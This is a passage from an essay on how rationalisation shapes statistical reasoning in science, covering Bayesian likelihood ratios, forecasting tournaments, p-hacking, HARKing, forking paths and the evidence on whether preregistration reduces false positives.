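Garber also identified a case in which Glymour's conclusion is correct. If someone constructs a hypothesis specifically to account for E, the hypothesis should gain no further support from E, because its initial probability already reflects the fit. Suppose a man thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone has rigged a lottery with 14 million possible results, and has no idea which result they would want. After the draw, he proposes that someone rigged it to produce exactly those numbers. The result was certain if his hypothesis is true and had a 1 in 14 million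 chance if the draw was fair, so the likelihood ratio is 14 million. But before the draw, his hypothesis was one of 14 million equally likely ways to rig the lottery, so its probability was 1 in 1,000 divided by 14 million. The likelihood ratio cancels that division, and he should still think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody rigged the draw.

Rationalisers can easily miss that when an excuse is made to fit the facts, fitting them makes it no more plausible than it was to begin with.

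### Whether explicit probabilities help

The best evidence on whether people reason better after training in probability comes from forecasting tournaments. After US intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, a research agency within the intelligence community sponsored a competition to find better ways of forecasting. Philip Tetlock, who had earlier tested experts' political forecasts, helped lead one of the five university teams, the Good Judgment Project.

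In four tournaments between 2011 and 2015, the project's volunteers put probabilities on events such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The project scored them with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened for each possible outcome, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 if it happens and 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28 if it doesn't. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating their actual credence, so they gain nothing by exaggerating.

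The project randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not. The training took an hour at most and covered how often similar events had happened, how much to revise a forecast on new evidence, the value of averaging independent estimates, and common biases. Trained forecasters had better Brier scores in every tournament, by 10%, 12%, 6% and 7% in successive years. The gap was about 0.6 of the typical spread between forecasters in the second year and about 0.3 in the third. Training also reduced overconfidence.

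These are good results for an hour's work, but they don't show that using numbers caused the improvement. Untrained forecasters also stated probabilities and received scores. In the first year, another group learned to question assumptions and imagine best and worst cases, with much less about probability, and improved by 11%. Among trained forecasters, explanations that mentioned similar past events were associated with better scores, while those that relied on the project's political science lessons weren't. But the forecasters chose which explanations to give, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison between randomly assigned groups.

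The tournaments also differ from the situations in which people usually rationalise. Few volunteers probably cared much whether a missile test took place, and they soon found out whether they were right. Dana, by contrast, wanted the $20, and nobody was going to score her opinion that she could keep it.

A common objection is that invented numbers make a guess look more precise than it is. A reader who isn't sure how reliable the signs are might give each a likelihood ratio between 1.2 and 2. Three signs would then justify a credence anywhere from 63% to 89%, a range hidden by the single figure of 77%. Some philosophers, including John Maynard Keynes, have held that evidence often supports a conclusion only to an imprecise degree. If so, a single figure can misrepresent the evidence even when the person has reasoned well.

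Stating the range answers part of the objection. Precision can also contain information. Members of the Good Judgment Project later rounded its forecasts into the broad categories that verbal expressions such as "likely" convey, and the forecasts became less accurate. The forecasters' finer distinctions therefore contained information on questions of that kind, with practice and feedback, but this doesn't support a figure of 77% for a question that nobody has scored.

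Estimating probabilities, even roughly, can make people consider a question they would otherwise skip. To work out how far the hostile commentary should lower his credence in Kant's arguments, Mitchell would have had to estimate how likely he was to find such a commentary if the arguments were bad, and how likely if they were good. Both probabilities were close to 1, because philosophers have been attacking the *Critique of Pure Reason* for over two centuries and he was ready to use any other harsh commentary instead. Finding this one should therefore have barely changed his credence.

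## Frequentist tests and plans fixed in advance

Frequentist statisticians try to avoid the kind of estimates Mitchell would have needed. They decide beforehand how they will collect evidence and which results will count, then calculate how often that method would mislead them. Most researchers in psychology, medicine and economics work this way. Their problems with it over the past fifteen years are a well-documented example of professionals finding reasons after seeing the answer.

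### What a p-value is

For a frequentist, a probability is how often something happens over many repetitions. A coin either favours heads or it doesn't, so frequentists give probabilities only to the results of tossing it, not to the hypothesis that it favours heads.

Suppose someone suspects that a coin favours heads and tosses it 12 times. A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that there is nothing to find, which here means that the coin is fair. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one that occurred. If the coin lands heads 9 times, the results at least as extreme are 9, 10, 11 and 12 heads. These account for 220 + 66 + 12 + 1 = 299 of the 4,096 possible sequences, so the p-value is about 0.073.

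By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant, and reject the null hypothesis, if the p-value is 0.05 or less. Nine heads are not enough, but ten would be, with a p-value of 0.019. People who always follow this rule will, in the long run, reject no more than 5% of the true null hypotheses they test.

That 5% is the rule's false-positive rate over repeated use, not the probability that a particular significant result is wrong. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, and their tests detect 80% of the real effects. They will get 80 true positives and 45 false ones (5% of 900), so 36% of their significant results will be wrong.

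Because the p-value covers all results "at least as extreme" as the one observed, for 9 heads it includes the probability of getting 10, 11 or 12. It therefore depends on what the experimenter would have concluded from results that didn't happen. If 9 tails would also have led them to call the coin biased, the p-value is 0.146, twice as large, for the same tosses. Nobody can calculate it without knowing the whole procedure, and the surest way to know the procedure is to fix it before seeing the data.

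The American Statistical Association warned in 2016 that nobody can draw valid conclusions from p-values without at least knowing how many analyses the researchers ran, and which. The statistician Andrew Gelman replied in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values* (2016) that one also needs to know which analyses the researchers would have run on different data.

The simplest way to go wrong is to run many tests. Suppose a researcher tests whether each of 20 foods causes headaches, and none does. Each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, so if the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the researcher then publishes only the result for cheese, with a correctly calculated p-value of 0.03, readers are in the same position as the naive reader who saw three signs for box B.

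The researcher could lower the threshold for each food to 0.05 ÷ 20 = 0.0025, which brings the chance of any false positive back to about 5%. But this works only if the researcher knows there were 20 tests and admits it.

### Analyses chosen after the result

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, used real data to report that listening to the Beatles makes people younger. They asked 20 students to listen to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece, and then to give their dates of birth. After adjusting for the ages of the students' fathers, they found that the students who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others (p = 0.040).

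They then published a full account of the same study. They had recruited 34 students and played some of them a third song. They had also asked for the students' mothers' ages, political orientation, opinion of diners and much else. They checked the results after roughly every ten students and had not decided in advance when to stop. Without the adjustment for fathers' ages, the p-value was 0.33.

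To measure how much such choices matter, Simmons and his colleagues generated 15,000 random datasets with no real effect and counted how often a flexible researcher would find an effect at the 5% level.

| What the researcher is free to do | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Measure two related outcomes, and report either one or their average | 9.5% |
| Test after 20 people per group, then add 10 per group if the result isn't significant | 7.7% |
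| Take account of participants' sex or not | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions, and report any two or all three | 12.6% |
| All of the above | 60.7% |

If the researchers with 1,000 hypotheses took all four liberties, they would get about 546 false positives and find at most 100 real effects.

The simulations show what flexibility could do, but not how often researchers use it. Simmons and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted deciding when to stop collecting data after looking at the results. They also examined how researchers handled implausibly fast reaction times in roughly 30 articles from one journal. Some discarded the fastest 2.5% of responses, while others discarded anything faster than 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. Because each rule is defensible, a researcher can adopt the one that gives a significant result without feeling uneasy.

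They argued that when the right analysis is unclear, researchers who want a significant result tend to conclude, with convincing self-justification, that the right analysis is the one that produced it. They did not think that their colleagues were cheating. This is rationalisation in the strict sense, because a distorting factor, the wish for a publishable result, steers a sincere search for reasons to prefer one analysis, and the article doesn't mention that wish. The manager did the same thing with a score sheet when she decided, after meeting Tom, that the interview deserved 40%.

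### Hypotheses chosen after the result

Researchers can also keep the analysis and change the hypothesis. The social psychologist Norbert Kerr (1998) named this HARKing, short for "hypothesising after the results are known", and defined it as presenting a hypothesis based on one's results as if one had held it beforehand. A researcher might expect a drug to improve memory, find that it does so only in older women, and write an introduction that gives reasons for studying older women, as if that had been the plan.

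Researchers who do this knowingly are misleading their readers, not rationalising. But some may come to believe their own introductions. The people who wrote essays against their own views for Bem and McConnell thought afterwards that they had held the new opinion all along, and a scientist who spends six months writing up a finding could easily make the same mistake about a hypothesis.

The remaining problem can arise even when researchers are honest and have no wish for a particular result. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, describe researchers who run only one analysis but would have run a different, equally reasonable one if the data had come out differently. Their p-values are too small, even though they can truthfully say that they never tried several tests and picked the best.

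One of Gelman and Loken's examples is a study by Alec Beall and Jessica Tracy, who reported that women near peak fertility were three times as likely as other women to wear red or pink. Beall and Tracy insisted that they had set out to test one hypothesis derived from earlier research, and Gelman and Loken accepted this. But a result for red alone or for pink alone would also have fitted that hypothesis. Beall and Tracy counted days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle as fertile and compared them with all other days. In the same year and the same journal, another team studying fertility and voting compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25. If many women had worn red in the first few days of the cycle, Beall and Tracy could have excluded those days by adopting the other team's rule, and cited the literature in support.

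Suppose a researcher studies equal numbers of men and women, looks at a graph, and then tests either everyone or whichever sex shows the clearer difference. A theory could explain a difference in everyone, in men only or in women only. If there is no real difference, at least one of the three possible tests will be significant at the 5% level between 11% and 12% of the time, even though the researcher runs only one.

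Some choices that depend on the data are harmless. Rubin (2017) gives the example of a researcher who drops a question from a questionnaire if people's answers to it don't agree well with their other answers. The analysis then depends on the sample, but if the agreement between answers is unrelated to the difference being tested, each version of the test has a false-positive rate of 5%, and so does the whole procedure. The problem arises when the result of the test influences the choice.

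Forking paths resemble rationalisation in that a pattern in the data shapes the search and the researcher doesn't report this. Schwitzgebel and Ellis's Test A gives a similar answer for both, since a researcher whose theory could have absorbed any of a dozen patterns would probably have stayed confident if this one had been missing. But a researcher with no stake in the outcome can also go down a forking path, so there may be no distorting factor. The mistake is then closer to the one the nurse would make by counting a baby's colour twice, because the researcher uses the data to choose the hypothesis and then uses them again, as if they were new, to test it.

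### Twelve tosses and two plans

A Bayesian could agree with nearly all of this, since anyone who hides 19 tests has shown readers selected evidence. Bayesians and frequentists disagree about cases where nobody has hidden anything.

The earlier coin landed heads 9 times in 12 tosses, which gives a p-value of 0.073 if the plan was to toss it 12 times. If the plan was instead to toss until the third tail, which came on the twelfth toss, the p-value is the chance that a fair coin needs 12 or more tosses to produce three tails. This requires at most two tails in the first 11 tosses, which happens in 1 + 11 + 55 = 67 of 2,048 sequences. The p-value is then 0.033, so the same tosses are significant at the 5% level.

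The likelihood ratio is the same under both plans. Suppose one hypothesis is that the coin lands heads 75% of the time and the other is that it is fair. Under the first plan, the probability of the result is 220 × 0.75⁹ × 0.25³ for the biased coin and 220 × 0.5¹² for the fair one. Under the second plan, 55 replaces 220 in both, because the last toss has to be a tail. The 220 or 55 cancels, so the ratio is about 4.8 either way.

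(A reader should be wary of that 4.8, because 75% is exactly the share of heads that occurred. A Bayesian who had thought every degree of bias towards heads equally probable would get a ratio of about 2.7. This figure too is the same under both plans.)

Bayesians conclude that the plan does not affect what the tosses show about the coin. It seems absurd that two researchers who watched the same 12 tosses should draw different conclusions because one had meant to stop at 12 tosses and the other at the third tail.

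The philosopher Deborah Mayo has given a detailed reply, most recently in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018). Mayo holds that data support a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, one that would very probably have shown the claim to be false if it were. A test's severity depends on what it would have done with other data, so two procedures that produce the same tosses may not have tested the coin equally well. Mayo also objects to describing the stopping rule as a mere private intention, because the choice of null hypothesis and the number of tosses reflect the experimenter's intentions too, and that doesn't make them irrelevant.

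Mayo's point is much stronger when researchers stop collecting data once they like the result. In simulations by Simmons and colleagues, a researcher who started with 10 people in each group and tested again after each new pair, up to 50, found a false effect 22% of the time. With no upper limit, the researcher would be certain to reach significance eventually, so the claim would have run no risk of failing the test.

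Bayesians answer that their own measure can't so easily mislead them. Suppose the diamond is in box A, each sign on the boxes points to the right box with a probability of 0.6, and the number of signs is unlimited. Someone who wants to believe in B decides to keep examining signs until B is eight ahead, which would justify a credence of 96%. The chance of B ever getting one sign ahead is 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or two-thirds, so the chance of it ever getting eight ahead is (2/3)⁸, or about 4%. In general, the chance that the likelihood ratio will ever reach 20 in favour of a particular false hypothesis over the true one is at most 1 in 20, however long someone keeps looking.

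This is a strong reply, but the guarantee holds for hypotheses and probabilities that the person settled beforehand. The statistician Peter Armitage raised a problem case around 1960. Suppose an effect is exactly zero, and a Bayesian starts by treating every size as equally probable. A researcher who keeps collecting data for long enough can then make this Bayesian 95% sure that the effect lies in a range that excludes zero. Bayesians reply that someone who thinks the effect might be exactly zero should give zero some probability from the start, rather than spreading credence so evenly. That seems right, but then the protection against being misled in this way comes from the prior.

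A real experiment shows how much can depend on this. In 2011 Daryl Bem, the psychologist who proposed self-perception theory, reported that students could guess which side of a screen an erotic picture would appear on. They were right 53.1% of the time, with a p-value of 0.01. Gelman and Loken point out that if a Bayesian starts by treating every success rate as equally probable, the same data give a probability of over 99% that the students could do better than chance. They reject that starting assumption because earlier attempts to show that people can foresee the future had mostly failed.

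Simmons and colleagues rejected Bayesian statistics as a solution to false positives because it gives researchers more tests to try and lets them choose priors after seeing the data. Researchers can avoid the second problem by writing the prior down beforehand, but that is itself a plan fixed in advance.

Frequentists can allow early looks at the data if they plan the looks and use a stricter threshold at each one. In drug trials with two equally spaced looks, for example, researchers can keep the overall false-positive rate at 5% by requiring a p-value below about 0.029 each time. The two sides still disagree in principle, but in practice both want to see all the tosses and to know which assumptions were made in advance.

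### Predicting data and fitting them

A similar question arises about scientific theories. Sometimes a theorist knows the data and builds a theory to fit them, which philosophers call accommodation. Sometimes the theory comes first and correctly predicts the data. Many scientists find the second case more impressive. Keynes thought they were wrong, because the logical relation between a theory and the data is the same whichever came first.

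In 1988 the philosopher Patrick Maher gave an example against Keynes. One person watches 99 tosses of a coin, writes down the results, and adds a guess that the hundredth will be heads. Another writes down predictions for all 100 tosses beforehand and gets the first 99 right. Their lists and the 99 observed tosses are identical, yet everyone would trust the second person more about the hundredth. Getting 99 tosses right by luck is very unlikely, so the correct predictions are evidence that the second person's list came from a reliable method.

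In 2004 Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober used overfitting to explain how this applies to ordinary science, where nobody has such powers. Data contain accidents as well as regularities, and a flexible enough theory can fit both. Suppose a stall sells 1, 3, 2 and 5 lamps in its first four weeks. The straight line closest to these figures misses all four and gives 5.5 lamps for the fifth week. A cubic curve passes through all four and gives 19. The curve fits better because it reproduces every accidental rise and fall as if it were part of a pattern.

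Only a theorist who has seen the data can overfit a theory to them. So if we don't know how carefully the theorist worked, a successful prediction is some evidence that the theory isn't overfitted. But the advantage of prediction is indirect. If we can see that the theorist kept the theory simple, or used a method that penalises complexity, accommodation may be just as good, or even better, since the theorist had more data to work with.

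This account fits the case of Mercury's orbit. General relativity has no adjustable quantity that Einstein could have set to produce the right answer, so the theory could not have been overfitted to the orbit as the cubic curve was to the lamps. But a researcher who can choose among 20 foods, both sexes and several age groups has a great deal to adjust.

The psychologist Mark Rubin distinguishes three practices that are usually grouped under Kerr's term HARKing. He argues that it is never acceptable to construct a new hypothesis from the results and then present those results as a test of it. He considers it always acceptable to retrieve a hypothesis from the published literature after seeing the results. In his view, researchers may suppress a hypothesis they held beforehand only if the study tested it poorly and it has no bearing on the conclusions.

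Critics often compare HARKing to a gunman who fires at a barn and then paints targets around the holes. In a summary of *The costs of HARKing*, Rubin imagines a sharpshooter who explains her result by claiming that she is a good shot but can't adjust for wind. Even if she came up with this claim after shooting and didn't say so, other people can use it to work out where her bullet should have landed and compare that with where it did. This comparison can give the claim some support, though Rubin would also want her to shoot again on windy and calm days.

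Rubin is right that a hypothesis with independent grounds doesn't lose them because someone remembered it late, which is the old distinction between discovery and justification. But a large literature offers many hypotheses, some of them contradictory, and a researcher who can retrieve one for any result has as much freedom as one who invents them. Whether this does harm depends on how probable the retrieved hypothesis already was. *HARKing: From Misdiagnosis to Misprescription*, by the philosopher Aydin Mohseni, makes a general argument of this kind and sets out when the practice makes findings more reliable and when it makes them less so. Jane's friends should also hear about anything she claimed before she fired. If she had boasted that she could hit any target in any weather, they have learned that the boast was false.

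### Whether preregistration works

Preregistration means publicly fixing a study's hypothesis and analysis before the researchers see the data. For frequentists it makes the error rates meaningful, and for Bayesians it helps show that nobody has selected the evidence. Preregistration can't fix a poor measurement. In a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan, then agrees to publish the article whatever the results.

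Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary articles. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports.

The 96% figure can't be the true success rate of the tests researchers ran. If tests detect 80% of real effects, which is better than many psychology experiments manage, then even researchers whose every hypothesis was true would get positive results only 80% of the time. Some of the difference between the formats may arise because researchers choose which one to use, and may send their riskier ideas, or repeats of studies they doubt, to journals that have promised to publish. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the fixed plan from the effect of the promise to publish.

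Preregistration without that promise has a weaker record. Researchers matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered, and found almost the same share of positive results: 69% in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. The preregistered studies did have larger samples.

Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomised trials in leading economics journals. If researchers adjust their analyses until they reach significance, too many results should fall just past the threshold. In 83 of the articles, the researchers had registered their trials before the trials ended, but this excess was no smaller in their results than in the rest.

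Registration in economics can commit researchers to very little, however. The main registry requires an outline but not a detailed analysis plan, and only 44 of the 83 articles had one. About a third of the results in registered articles concerned outcomes that weren't in the registration, and some registrations listed outcomes as vague as "health outcomes". Among registered trials, the share of results that were marginally significant was about 10 percentage points lower for those with a detailed plan.

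People usually cite this comparison in favour of detailed plans, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Brodeur and colleagues added it after suggestions from other researchers and call it exploratory. The trials with plans also looked no better than unregistered trials, which is hard to explain if the plans made the difference. They suggest that economists who register their trials may differ from those who don't. They also posted a plan for their own study, but say they can't prove they did so before starting the analysis.

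Drug trials give clearer support. Decker and Ottaviani (2023) studied the results of trials that companies ran before a drug's approval and reported to ClinicalTrials.gov. The number of results jumped at the 5% significance threshold among trials that had not been preregistered, but not among those that had. Drug companies have a lot of money at stake, so this is also evidence about people who want a particular answer.

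In 2023 the psychologist John Protzko and 16 colleagues reported that four laboratories had tried to replicate one another's new findings and succeeded in 86% of attempts, compared with about 50% in earlier projects. They attributed this to methods that included preregistration. The journal, *Nature Human Behaviour*, retracted the article in 2024. The retraction notice, quoted in Jessica Hullman's *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024), lists a "lack of preregistration for measures and analyses supporting the titular claim", although the article had stated that they were preregistered. The notice also mentions choosing outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data.

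The authors included the head of the Center for Open Science, which campaigns for preregistration, and Leif Nelson, who had helped to write the article about the Beatles. Hullman, a computer scientist who reviewed the case for the journal, found only a handful of the registrations that the retracted article claimed for its pilot studies. She also found that its definition of an original discovery shifted between sections, which affected whether 86% counted as high. The retraction shows that people who know these dangers as well as anyone can still fit a story to results, or at least write one up without checking it against their plan, though it doesn't show that the 16 findings were false. The public records didn't prevent this, but critics were able to use them to discover it.

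Two large projects in *Nature* have since tested the literature that preregistration was supposed to improve. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) repeated the tests of 274 positive claims from articles published between 2009 and 2018. The results were significant and in the original direction for 151 of them, or 55%. The new studies were large enough to be very likely to detect effects of the original size, so the failures were not usually due to small samples.

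For *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, 457 analysts reanalysed data from 100 studies, with at least five working separately on each. They received the original data and one claim from the study, and analysed the data as they thought best. Of 504 reanalyses, 74% led to the same conclusion as the original, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. Only 34% of the estimated effects came close to the original estimate. For 34 of the 100 claims, every analyst agreed with the original conclusion. Experiments held up better than observational studies. Greater statistical expertise among the analysts made no visible difference.

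The new estimates were also smaller on average than the original ones (0.49 against 0.73 on the scale of Cohen's d). One would expect this if the original researchers had favoured analyses that gave large effects, though the reanalysts may have favoured analyses that gave small ones.

These results show a limit of preregistration that would remain even if everyone followed their plans exactly. A plan prevents the data from influencing the choice of analysis, but it doesn't make that analysis the only reasonable one. A colleague who had written a different plan, just as early and honestly, might have reached a different answer. A researcher can deal with this by listing the defensible analyses in advance, running all of them, and publishing all the results, including how many support the claim and how many count against it.
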